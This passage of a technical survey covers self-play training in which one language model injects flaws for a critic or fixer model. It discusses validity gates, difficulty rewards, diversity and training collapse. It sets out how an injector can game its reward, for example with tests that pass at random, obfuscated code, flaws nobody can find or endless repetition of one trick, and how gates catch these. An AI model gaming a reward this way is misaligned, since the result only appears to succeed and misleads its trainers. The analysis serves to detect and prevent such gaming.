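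*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) uses a similar precaution to decide when to stop training. Training ends only after both players' average rewards and the detector's miss rate on validation data have been stable over two consecutive training windows. A trainer could likewise change the game only after the win rate has stayed outside its intended range for two windows. Variety is an exception, since most of it can disappear in a single round.

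### Natural errors as the final measure

The win rate and the cross-play matrix both measure the players against each other, so neither can show whether the players are learning anything useful outside the game. In Choi and colleagues' injector-fixer game, each side kept improving against a fixed checkpoint of the other while the fixer got worse at repairing human-written bugs. The final measure has to be performance on errors that neither player produced, mixed with correct work.

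Injected flaws are a poor substitute for real ones, even in the same material. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's models missed real bugs in 28 of 504 attempts and injected bugs in only 9 of 504. The injected bugs were simple changes to a single operator, so a trained injector might narrow the gap or reverse it.

Showing that the injected flaws resemble natural ones isn't enough either. In the arithmetic experiments of *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the injected errors covered nearly all the kinds of error the models made naturally, yet training on them didn't teach the models to correct themselves. Self-correction is a different task from criticizing someone else's work, but the result is a reason to test the critic directly instead of relying on the resemblance.

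The natural test set should draw on several sources, since a critic may improve on one and get worse on another. It also has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. Choi and colleagues used 127 bugs from each of four sources. On the bugs made by one small language model, standard self-play scored 1.5 points below training with a frozen injector, a difference of two bugs. They chose their checkpoints using 81 other tasks, which is worth copying because a test score is partly luck if the trainer also used it to pick the best round.

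## Flaws that beat the critic but teach it nothing, and the checks against them

An injector is rewarded whenever the critic misses a flaw. The reward is the same whether the critic should have caught the flaw or nobody could have found it, so training reinforces both kinds. The injector can therefore end up relying mostly on a trick that teaches the critic nothing, while its win rate makes it look skilled.

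### Six ways to win without teaching anything

| What the injector does | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a change that isn't an error | It rewrites 2(x + 3) = 10 as x + 3 = 5, and the critic rightly accepts the step | Running tests, or checking whether the change leads to wrong answers |
| Makes an error that the available evidence can't reveal | It changes 412 patients to 421 in a summary, and the critic never sees the study | A reviewer who knows where the error is but has only the critic's evidence |
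| Makes the outcome random | It adds a test that passes one time in five, whatever the code does | Running the same test several times |
| Hides an error by obfuscation | It flips one sign, then scrambles the names and structure of the whole program | A limit on how much the injector may change |
| Turns up one difficulty setting forever | It puts a wrong digit in a product of 5-digit numbers, then 8-digit, then 12-digit | Comparing flaws by the skill needed to find them |
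| Makes a real error unlike any natural mistake | It makes a function fail only when the input is exactly 7,919 | Comparing flaws with recorded natural mistakes |

The altered patient count is a valid flaw because anyone with the study can show that it is wrong. The check uses the study, but the critic doesn't have it. The same mismatch can arise whenever a check relies on an answer key, hidden tests or the original text. A trainer could test for this mismatch by giving a strong model the critic's exact input and the flaw's location, then asking it to prove the error. If that model fails, the critic could probably only have guessed. Rewarding lucky guesses teaches the critic to flag numbers it can't verify, which causes more false alarms.

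A check can detect some of these problems only by looking at many flaws together. For example, one wrong digit in a 12-digit product is a reasonable exercise, but it becomes a problem when the injector produces little else.

### Why a clever injector might stop teaching

Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough injector would end up using tricks like these. In their injector-fixer game, the injector earns most when the fixer succeeds on roughly a fifth of its attempts. If an injector could hold the success rate there whatever the fixer did, it would get the best available score and have no incentive to change strategy. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant.

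The argument closes one loophole at a time:

1. If the injector can write the tests, it can write one that draws a random number and passes with the target probability.
2. If the trainer requires tests to give the same result every time, the test can derive its "random" number from the text of the submitted code. The same repair then always gets the same result, but different repairs pass or fail as if by chance.
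3. If the trainer requires the original code to pass, the test can recognize that code and let it through.
4. If the trainer doesn't let the injector touch the tests, the injector can put the random failure in the program itself and obfuscate the whole codebase so that the fixer can't find it.

In the last case, the fixer's best response is to do nothing. Wei and colleagues concede in a footnote that the strategy is not technically dominant, because the fixer could still make the code worse. But it gains nothing by doing so, and it learns nothing either way.

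A "tunnel-vision" injector needs less freedom. It picks one kind of task with adjustable difficulty, such as long multiplication, and adds digits as the solver improves. It can also chain tasks. If the solver gets each task right 80% of the time, a chain of seven lowers its success rate to 21%. If the solver improves to 90%, a chain of 15 has the same effect. The solver improves only at one narrow skill, and the injector never has to try anything else.

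How much of this applies to a given game depends on what the injector can change. The obfuscation strategy works only if the injector can write arbitrary programs, as it can in Wei and colleagues' game. The test files in that game come from the original repository, but the injector writes the script that runs them and the parser that reads the results, and either one might still make the verdict random. SPC's injector can rewrite only one step of a solution, which leaves little room for obfuscation. Randomness also helps the injector only if the reward favors a middling success rate, because an injector that earns +1 for every miss does better with a flaw that nobody can find.

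None of these strategies appeared in the experiments, but the training runs lasted only 150 steps, so their absence is weak evidence about longer runs. Wei and colleagues describe the analysis as theoretical and suggest that an injector unaware of its own situation might never discover the strategies, even if it were superintelligent. They did see cruder failures. Training became unstable and produced gibberish when they tried to extend it, and when they had the model describe its bugs, the descriptions tended to copy the tests or collapse into identical patterns.

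Longer runs in other work come closer to the prediction. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write theorems for a solver to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They argue that, over long runs, the problem writer learns to exploit its reward with artificially complex problems that don't help the solver. Checking the proofs in Lean doesn't detect this, since a pointless theorem can have a valid proof. To prevent it, they have the same model play a third role, a "Guide", which scores each problem on how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems that the solver hasn't yet solved. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

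Wei and colleagues conclude instead that the game should stop well before the injector finds its best strategy. They advise grounding the injector in a large and varied collection of real code and keeping its behavior close to its original instructions. In their view, the injector should learn only to pass the validity checks and judge difficulty roughly.

### Bugs that are too trivial

An injector can also fail by doing too little. Wei and colleagues compared three ways of instructing their injector. In the first, they only asked it for bugs. In the second, they told it to delete substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable. In the third, they alternated at random between having it delete code and having it undo past changes from the project's version history.

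The plain request worked worst. It tended to produce superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which gave the fixer little to learn from. Deletion did better, because the fixer had to work out what was missing, and the mixture with old changes did best. The differences were small, and scores on one of the two benchmarks have a standard error of about 2 points, so the exact ranking is less certain than the finding that plain requests tend to produce trivial bugs.

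Regardless of the instructions, the validity checks required every bug to change a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of tests. These requirements did not prevent shallow bugs, because an injector can make a one-line change in each of several files.

### How a validity gate works

A validity gate decides which inserted flaws enter the game. In code, it can run the program. In mathematics, a single step has no tests to run, so Chen and colleagues measure what the altered step does to the rest of the solution:

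1. A solver model completes the solution several times from the original step. It must reach the right answer at least 75% of the time.
2. The same model completes the solution several times from the altered step. It must never reach the right answer.

The first condition excludes problems that the solver would probably have failed anyway. The second requires the change to do total damage.

The gate keeps invalid flaws away from the critic, but it doesn't train the injector to stop making them. SPC does that separately by using failed alterations as negative examples. After a round of training without this penalty, only 12.1% of the injector's steps passed the gate. Chen and colleagues also found that the flaws that passed fooled the starting critic 19.6% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained injector's flaws did. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that were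 real flaws and got past the critic, which fell from 4.4% for the untrained injector to 2.4% after the round without the penalty.

Wei and colleagues check their bugs by running the code:

1. They run the chosen tests on the original code, and enough of them must pass.
2. They apply the bug. It must change enough files, and enough of the passing tests must now fail.
3. They apply a second patch, also written by the injector, that removes or weakens tests to hide the bug. Some of the failing tests must now pass. The fixer later sees this patch in reverse, as a description of what the code should do.
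4. They restore each changed file in turn, leaving the others broken. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass, or they reject the bug.

The last step, which they call inverse mutation testing, stops the injector from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which inserts bugs into machine-learning projects, instead keeps a change only if automated checks confirm that the change alters the trained model's performance. A separate "Oracle" then distinguishes verified bugs from decoys, which the grader ignores.

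### What gates get wrong

SPC's gate rejects real errors that the solver recovers from. If the solver writes 2x + 3 = 10 and then corrects it even once, the error counts as invalid. A stronger solver would recover more often, so the gate would reject more real errors. The 75% condition also excludes problems that are hard for the solver, where a critic might be most useful.

The same gate can admit a correct step that merely confuses the solver. This is more likely with few completions, because they can all fail by chance. If a harmless but distracting change cuts the solver's success rate to 30%, four completions would all fail 24% of the time, and 16 would all fail 0.3% of the time.

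Restoring files one at a time can cause a different error, rejecting a real bug whose parts are closely connected. Suppose a bug breaks two files, and every failing test needs both of them to work. Restoring either file alone leaves all the tests failing, so the gate rejects the bug. Restoring files in pairs as well would fix this, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of files the bug breaks.

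Choi and colleagues use a simpler check. They accept a program as buggy if it runs and fails at least one test, but discard programs with errors such as an undefined name. This stops the injector from just breaking the program, but it also removes some typos that programmers make. They also dropped 26 programming tasks because the supposedly correct solutions failed their own tests. On those tasks, even a harmless edit could have counted as a bug.

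None of these gates can detect whether a flaw is obfuscated, repetitive or unnatural. A filter that keeps problems of medium difficulty can't replace a gate, because a solver's answers vary across attempts on badly made problems as well as on hard ones. In one of the runs in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, 510 problems fell within the intended difficulty range. GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 of them well posed, but only 163 had correct answers.

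### How much a gate matters

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without a gate. One 4-billion-parameter model plays both a proposer, which writes a short Python program and an input, and a solver, which predicts the output. The proposer's reward is the share of solver attempts that fail, so an impossible task earns the maximum. The gate accepts a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, anything in the right format is accepted.

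They also varied what counted as a correct answer. The solver's reward depended either on the program's true output or on how many of the solver's other attempts gave the same answer. The proposer's difficulty score used either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. To separate the effects of training from the quirks of Python, they repeated the experiment in a small invented language whose programs always output exactly one integer.

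| Gate | Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
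| Before training | | | about 14% | about 53% |

In Python, the solver improved in all three gated setups and collapsed in all four ungated ones. Even a reward based on the true output did not prevent the collapse. The proposer began writing programs whose output depended on Python's internal randomization, on how the computer displays decimals, or on side effects. This is the random outcome that Wei and colleagues warned about, and it happened without a clever plan, as unpredictable programs filled the training pool.

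In the invented language, a solver rewarded for the true output did not collapse without a gate, because the language cannot express an ambiguous program. This narrows the claim, though the solver didn't clearly learn either. Each of these scores comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gated runs' gains of 7 to 10 points are also less certain than the gains in Python.

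A solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts failed in both languages. The attempts can earn full reward by all giving the same wrong answer, which is easiest on ambiguous tasks. In Python, the difference between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy reached almost the maximum of 1 within about 200 steps. With the gate on, the difference stayed near zero when neither role's reward used the true output.

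Pu and colleagues found that, in ungated runs where the solver was rewarded for agreement, scoring the proposer against the true output brought on the collapse sooner than scoring it against its own claims. They call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Their explanation is that the better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, and the solver's attempts converge faster on a shared answer to a clean program, whether or not that answer is right. Improving one side's reward can therefore make things worse if the other side's reward is faulty.

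The Python runs show the speed difference, but the explanation for it is less certain. In the invented language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 38% and the other at 18%. This is the opposite of what one might expect, although the paradox concerns speed, not the final score. The paradox also disappears when the gate is on. For critics, rewarding agreement among a critic's own verdicts is a risk to avoid when the injector's edit already provides a label.

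Pu and colleagues then tested a leaky gate, which admitted a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. Neither reward in this setup depended on the true output, which made the runs especially fragile. With a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new programs barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak but fell to 0.4% with a 40% leak. Even at 40%, the average over a wider mix of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level, so a broad benchmark would not have revealed the collapse.

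Loosening the gate later didn't help. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the run that stayed strict. The same leak did much less damage when it was there from the beginning, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs and that the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously.

A strict gate also doesn't guarantee a supply of new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had learned what it could from the stored tasks. Letting in more invalid programs did not enlarge the pool until training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues blame the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

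These experiments had no critic, but a gate that lets harmless edits through would harm one more directly. Those edits carry the label "flawed", so the critic earns reward for raising false alarms. The harm also grows as the critic improves, because a good critic correctly accepts the harmless edits and loses reward for it.

### Real bugs that are the wrong bugs

A bug can pass every validity test and still be a poor training example. In Choi and colleagues' injector-fixer game, both sides kept improving against fixed opponents, but the fixer's scores on bugs from outside the game rose early and then fell. They fell most on bugs that people had written or edited. The unit tests could confirm that an edit broke the program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake.

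Their remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses a reference set of 900 bugs from the benchmark's four sources but from different programming tasks. The fixer sometimes trains on a reference bug instead of an injected one. The injector gets a bonus when its edit resembles the most similar reference edits more closely than its recent edits did on average. A separate model measures the resemblance by turning each edit into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

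The average fix rate was 25.8% for the base model and 29.1% after ordinary self-play. Mixing in reference bugs raised it to 29.5%, the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, and using both raised it to 36.1%. The standard error of each average is about 2 points, so neither change clearly helped by itself, but the combination's 7-point gain over ordinary self-play is less likely to be chance. Plausibly, the bonus improves the injector's bugs while the reference bugs keep the fixer from forgetting what realistic ones look like.

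Most of the gain came from bugs made by language models:

| Source of the bugs | Base model | Self-play | Anchored Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| People editing a model's code | 30.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 21.3% |

On human-made bugs, ordinary self-play still finished more than 5 points above the base model, so its decline was from an earlier peak. Anchoring added only about two more repairs out of 127. Choi and colleagues chose their checkpoints on separate validation tasks, which may have reduced the decline in the final scores. With a different base model, ordinary self-play lowered the score on human-made bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, while self-play with anchoring raised it to 58.3%.

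The human-made bugs aren't entirely natural either, because annotators inserted them with instructions to imitate realistic mistakes. The bugs from Qwen and gpt-oss came from those models' failed attempts at the task, so the largest gains were on mistakes that nobody had inserted deliberately.

The size of the advantage is unclear. In another comparison in the same paper, ordinary self-play with the same base model and shared weights averaged only 20.9%, and repaired 31.7% of the human-made bugs instead of 63.7%. Anchored Self-Play scored about the same as before, so anchoring added either 7 points or almost 15, depending on which self-play result is more typical. Self-play did just as badly when the injector and fixer had separate weights, so sharing weights did not cause the low scores.

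Anchoring also helps most on bugs like its references. With only human-made references, the fixer repaired 67.5% of human-made bugs, its best result on them, but its overall average fell to 34.4%. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, Anchored Self-Play scored 60.3% and ordinary self-play 58.7%. Even 50 reference bugs helped somewhat, so a trainer with few natural examples should probably still use them, choosing ones that resemble the work the critic will review.

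Restricting the injector to a menu of small, predefined edits rules out obfuscation almost completely, but the resulting fixer averaged about 23% across the four sources, below the untrained model. Wei and colleagues also get realistic bugs by reusing the fixer's own failed repairs, which are mistakes a model made while trying to write correct code. A critic's trainer could similarly use wrong solutions from the models the critic will review.

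### When the flaws become repetitive

An injector can also produce realistic flaws but repeat the same few. *R-Diverse* found this in R-Zero, where one model writes mathematics questions for another to solve. R-Zero penalizes questions whose wording is too similar to that of others in the same batch. That penalty fell over training, even as the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The solver's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the base model's 42.6.

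The penalty failed to catch the repetition because it compared only wording, and only within the current batch. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can require the same algebra as one about cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* instead translates each question into a short program that solves it, compares the programs, and penalizes similarity to a stored collection from earlier rounds. It also mixes some old questions into the solver's training. The share of duplicates then fell from 59% to 53%, and the solver was still improving after five rounds, with a score of 52.6. Without the stored collection, it scored 49.6.

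The equivalent for an injector would be to group flaws by what a critic must do to find them. A flipped sign in a physics problem and one in a tax calculation would then count as the same trick.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* forces variety more bluntly, by banning a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments available to the question writer in each batch, so no fixed template works for long. With 8-billion-parameter models, the 25% ban raised the solver's average score from 39.4 to 43.8. With 4-billion-parameter models, it lowered the score from 38.3 to 36.5, while the 15% ban raised it to 39.3. The method would also be awkward for an injector, which has to copy most of the correct work exactly, because banning a word in the original could force an unintended change.

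Controlling where the flaw goes is an easier way to get variety. SPC picks the step at random and offers the injector five types of error. Wei and colleagues don't control the location, and say that sampling repeatedly from one repository can produce duplicate bugs. They propose giving the injector a particular file or piece of code to work on. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains a writer of security flaws against a code reviewer, measures variety by the number of distinct training conditions, not flaws. By that measure, a thousand bugs from the same few places provide little variety. When Wei and colleagues trained on 23 repositories, all from the projects in their benchmarks, the fixer did no better than one trained on a larger set of unrelated projects.

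## Rewarding the injector for flaws of a chosen difficulty

Under the plain win-lose reward, the injector receives 1 − s on average for a valid flaw, where s is the share of the critic's attempts that catch it. This is highest when s is 0, so the injector gets a higher reward for a flaw that nobody could find than for one the critic could learn from. As the injector improves, the catch rate falls toward zero.

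With a difficulty reward, the trainer measures the critic's catch rate s for each flaw and rewards the injector most when s falls somewhere between 0 and 1, so the injector no longer gains most from flaws the critic never catches. The same idea works in injector-fixer games, with s as the fix rate, and in games where one model writes problems from scratch for another to solve. Nearly all the evidence comes from these two kinds of games.

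### The formulas side by side

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a nearly minimal change to the reward. A single model writes short Python tasks and then tries to solve them. Its reward for writing a task is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so harder tasks earn a higher reward. The exception is a task with s = 0, which earns nothing.

Other games aim for medium difficulty. In R-Zero, the game whose mathematics questions became repetitive, the question writer earns 1 − 2|m − ½|, according to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on it. Here m is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer, right or wrong. A question can therefore earn the maximum when half the attempts agree on a wrong answer. With a critic that has only two possible verdicts, the share of correct verdicts gives the same reward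 as the share of the most common verdict. If 30% of attempts return "incorrect" and 70% return "correct", the formula gives 0.6 for either share, so a trainer can use the catch rate.

The product s(1 − s), the variance of a yes-or-no reward, also peaks at one half. It rewards the injector for the variance that drives the opponent's learning.

Choi and colleagues give their injector the same reward of 1 for any bug whose fix rate falls inside a chosen range. The injector gets −α for a valid bug that the fixer always or never repairs, 0 for other valid bugs, and −1 for an invalid bug. The fixer makes four attempts per bug, so the only possible fix rates between 0% and 100% are 25%, 50% and 75%. If the range covers all three, the reward for valid bugs depends only on whether the four attempts had mixed results.

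Wei and colleagues give their injector:

- −1 if the bug is invalid
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The table shows the reward each rule gives for a valid flaw. The product is multiplied by 4 so that it peaks at 1, and the example band runs from 25% to 75%. The last column gives the true success rate at which the injector's reward is highest when the trainer measures s from eight attempts.

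| Rule | s = 0 | s = 1/8 | s = 1/4 | s = 1/2 | s = 3/4 | s = 1 | Best true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-lose, 1 − s | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Wei and colleagues | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.80 | 0.26 |
| 1 − 2\|s − ½\| | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
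| Flat band | −α | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −α | 0.50 |

Wei and colleagues adapted their rule from Zhao and colleagues'. For valid flaws, their reward equals Zhao and colleagues' reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. In a group where every flaw is valid, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels both changes, so the two rules produce identical advantages.

The two differ mainly in how they score invalid work. *Absolute Zero* gives an invalid task −1, a full point less than an unsolvable one. On the same scale, Wei and colleagues score an invalid bug only 0.11 below a bug that the fixer never repairs. Their injector has a strong incentive to get the difficulty right, but little incentive to produce a real, unfixable bug rather than an invalid one.

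### What the rule really aims for

Taken literally, Wei and colleagues' formula gives the injector the highest reward when the fixer's success rate is as low as possible without being zero. But the trainer estimates that rate from only eight attempts. A bug that the fixer repairs 1% of the time will usually fail to be repaired in all eight, which gives the injector a reward of −0.8. The injector therefore earns the most, on average, from somewhat easier bugs.

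Let p be the true success rate, G the number of attempts, and a the penalty for a valid bug at either extreme (0.8 here).

1. On average, s equals p. If the formula 1 − (1 + a)s applied everywhere, the expected reward would be 1 − (1 + a)p.
2. When every attempt succeeds, the formula already gives −a, so nothing needs correcting there.
3. When every attempt fails, the formula would give 1, but the rule gives −a. The injector loses 1 + a, and this happens with probability (1 − p)^G.

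The expected reward is therefore

R(p) = 1 − (1 + a)p − (1 + a)(1 − p)^G

Setting its derivative to zero gives G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so the best success rate for the injector is

p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))

The target depends only on the number of attempts, not on the penalty a, so a trainer who finds the bugs too hard can't fix that by making the penalty harsher.

With eight attempts, the target is about p = 0.26, where the expected reward is 0.37, compared with 0.09 at p = 0.5 and −0.28 at p = 0.05. Wei and colleagues put the target at "around 0.2", which makes little practical difference because the expected reward at 0.2 is still 0.34. The formula also shows how the target changes with the number of attempts.

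| Attempts per flaw | Injector's best success rate | Mixed groups at that rate | Mixed groups at 0.5 | Reward variance, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 82% | 87.5% | 93% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 91% | 99.2% | 76% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 95% | over 99.9% | 56% |

Under this rule, doubling the number of attempts, G, just to measure difficulty more accurately also rewards the injector for making harder flaws. As G grows, the target falls toward zero, which is also the target under the win-lose reward.

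### The injector's target and the learner's needs

The critic or fixer gets its strongest signal from bugs on which it succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), but with eight attempts per bug the injector earns most at p = 0.26. This mismatch does only modest harm, because nine in ten groups of attempts still contain both successes and failures. It would be more serious if the injector overshot to p = 0.05, where most groups contain only failures and give no signal. The injector's expected reward is negative there, but about a third of such bugs still earn a high score because at least one attempt succeeds by luck.

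Aiming below one half can also be reasonable because the opponent keeps learning. A flaw that it catches a quarter of the time today may be well matched to it a little later. A trainer who wants a different target can change the shape of the reward. With s(1 − s), the expected reward is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), which peaks at 0.5 for any number of attempts. Wei and colleagues note that the general form s^a(1 − s)^b peaks near a/(a + b), where a and b are now just exponents. The trainer could use s(1 − s)³ to target about one quarter. With eight attempts, the expected reward then peaks at a true catch rate of about 0.29.

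Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested the choice of target difficulty directly by replacing the reward in the *Absolute Zero* game with one that peaks at a solve rate of one half. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and the variety of the model's outputs changed little. They concluded that R-Zero's success with a similar reward probably came from other parts of the system.

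That is evidence that moving the target to 0.5 wouldn't help much, but it is a weak test of the argument from mixed groups. *Absolute Zero* compares each reward with an average for its role and type of task, so even a task the solver always fails can produce a training signal. The choice of target might matter more in a game that uses group-relative advantages.

### From fix rates to catch rates

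The same formulas apply to a critic if s is its catch rate, but a success rate of 0.26 means something different when the critic can succeed by guessing.

A fixer almost never repairs a bug by accident, but a critic that gives only a verdict can catch any flaw by accident. It will reject work with a flaw it can't detect as often as it rejects correct work. SPC's critic wrongly rejected 32% of correct steps on PRM800K before the game began, so an error that such a critic couldn't detect at all would have a catch rate of about 0.32. With eight attempts, Wei and colleagues' rule would give that error a reward of 0.34, which is nearly the maximum, even though the reward is meant to rule out hopeless flaws.

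One remedy is to base the reward on the stricter catch rate, which counts only flaws that the critic locates correctly. Another is to correct for guessing. Suppose the critic either sees a flaw or, failing that, rejects the work at its usual false alarm rate f. The share of attempts on which it really sees the flaw is then

(s − f) / (1 − f)

With a false alarm rate of f = 0.32, a real detection rate of 0.26 corresponds to a raw catch rate of about 0.50. This correction is rough because false alarm rates vary between pieces of work, but it suggests that a trainer should set the target well above the false alarm rate.

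Finding a flaw and repairing it can also be difficult for different reasons. A deleted module is easy to notice but takes work to rebuild, while a reversed inequality may be very hard to notice and trivial to correct. If a trainer scores an injector by fix rate and then uses its flaws to train a critic, the reward may favor flaws that are easy to find.

There is also less reason to avoid a catch rate of zero than a fix rate of zero, because a flaw that the critic always misses could still be useful for supervised training if the critic had enough evidence to find it.

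### Does rewarding difficulty help?

The clearest test found almost no benefit. Wei and colleagues trained one injector with their full reward and another with only +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. They compared the resulting fixers on 1,231 real software problems, 500 from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and 731 from the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They reported that feedback from the fixer gave "only a slight and largely negligible advantage".

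The game itself helped a good deal, although the difficulty part of the injector's reward contributed very little. With the full reward, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro over 150 training steps. It stayed ahead of a model trained in the same software environments on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal. The injector makes a long series of decisions about what to break and how, then receives one number, which doesn't show which decision made the bug too easy. The number is also unreliable. If the fixer repairs one bug 25% of the time and another 50% of the time, the first should usually earn more. But with eight attempts on each, the binomial formula shows that it does so only 69% of the time. The second earns more 19% of the time, and the rest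 are ties.

They also argue that bugs that are too easy or too hard do little harm. Real training data contains such problems too, and these make training less efficient without making the model worse.

Another explanation is that the injector adapted even without being rewarded for difficulty. The same weights play both roles, so what the model learns about repairing bugs can change the bugs it writes. Wei and colleagues also trained a fixer only on stored bugs from earlier self-play runs, after removing duplicate, invalid and unsolvable ones, and it did worse than full self-play. They take this as evidence that a changing supply of bugs matters, though writing bugs may also have been useful practice. Training the model only to inject bugs made it worse at repairing them.

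An injector with its own weights doesn't get this automatic adjustment, so the null result is less reassuring for someone training a separate injector. The validity checks also exclude some of the easiest bugs before the difficulty reward applies, because they require each bug to change several files and break several tests. And with a standard error of around 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, the experiment could have missed a small gain.

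Other experiments found modest effects, but most of them changed more than the difficulty reward. Zhao and colleagues stopped training their model to write tasks and trained it only to solve them. The average score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated this comparison with a coding model of the same size:

| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
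| Before self-play | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Also trained with the difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |

The difficulty reward added about two points on coding and none on mathematics. The solve-only row comes from a single run, while the last row averages three. In both studies, turning off the task writer's training also removed its incentive to write valid tasks. The gains of one or two points therefore reflect all of the task writer's training, and the difficulty term may account for only part of them. Wei and colleagues' experiment deserves more weight because it isolates that term.

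Telling the injector about difficulty in its prompt may work better than rewarding it for producing flaws of a chosen difficulty. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), one model writes specifications for programs, another model, the solver, writes the programs, and a formal verifier checks them. The specification writer's prompt includes earlier examples, each labelled with how difficult it was for the latest solver. Removing the labels lowered performance by 5.6% on average. Always showing the same examples, instead of drawing new ones from a growing collection, lowered it by 10.6%.

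This fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that a labelled example shows the writer what a difficult problem looks like, whereas a reward only scores the problem it has just written. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit it. Taking past tasks out of the prompt lowered their model's score by 3.0 points, about twice the drop from not training the task writer. A critic's trainer could do the equivalent by showing the injector a few earlier flaws with their catch rates, which would be easy to try.

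### Rewarding the structure of a problem

A trainer can also give the injector a more detailed score that doesn't depend on the opponent's attempts. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for optimization problems, such as planning production at the lowest cost. One 8-billion-parameter model writes a problem in words, along with its mathematical form and code to solve it. The same model then acts as the solver, seeing only the words.

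The problem writer's reward is the product of three scores. The first is 0 if the problem is invalid. The second is lower if the accompanying code gives the wrong answer. The third measures structure, including how many variables the problem actually uses and how closely its constraints are connected. Difficulty affects the reward indirectly, because the trainer adjusts the structural target after each round to match problems that the solver gets right between 25% and 75% of the time.

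The solver averaged 81.6% across six benchmarks with the detailed reward, 76.7% with a simple right-or-wrong score instead, and 75.1% when the problem writer wasn't trained. Most of the benefit of training the writer therefore came from the detail in the reward. Wei and colleagues' solve rate also added detail to a validity check, but it was a single noisy number, while structural scores are exact and relate directly to the writer's choices.

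Jiang and colleagues also compared their reward with one based on solve rates, and training with theirs gave higher scores on all six benchmarks. The solve-rate version averaged 69.8%. However, it used a different training method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected problems collected in advance, so the comparison doesn't show that a solve-rate reward would do worse under the same method. The solve-rate version also scored below the version with no training of the writer, so something about its setup was probably harmful.

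The structural reward also failed to put problems at the right difficulty. Over 15 rounds, the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the valid problems, and the trainer had to filter them out. A structural score for injected flaws might measure how many later steps depend on the altered one, or how far apart the clues to the error are. It would still need a check on how often the critic catches the flaws.

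### Rewarding what the opponent learns

A critic can learn very different things from two flaws with the same catch rate. One might be a common algebra mistake, while the other might involve an obscure feature of a programming library that the critic will never see again. A difficulty reward gives the injector the same score for both. This is why Choi and colleagues' injector could drift toward unrealistic bugs while its fix rates stayed in range, and why the worthless strategies in Wei and colleagues' theory are possible.

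The most direct solution, used by a method called SOAR, is to train a copy of the opponent on the new problems, test it, and reward the injector for any improvement. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, each update of the problem writer required 16 short training runs, and all 64 problems in a batch shared one score. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours, and the model finished below its starting level. This was a single run, and the reimplementation differed from the original in five ways, so the result mainly shows how much compute the method takes.

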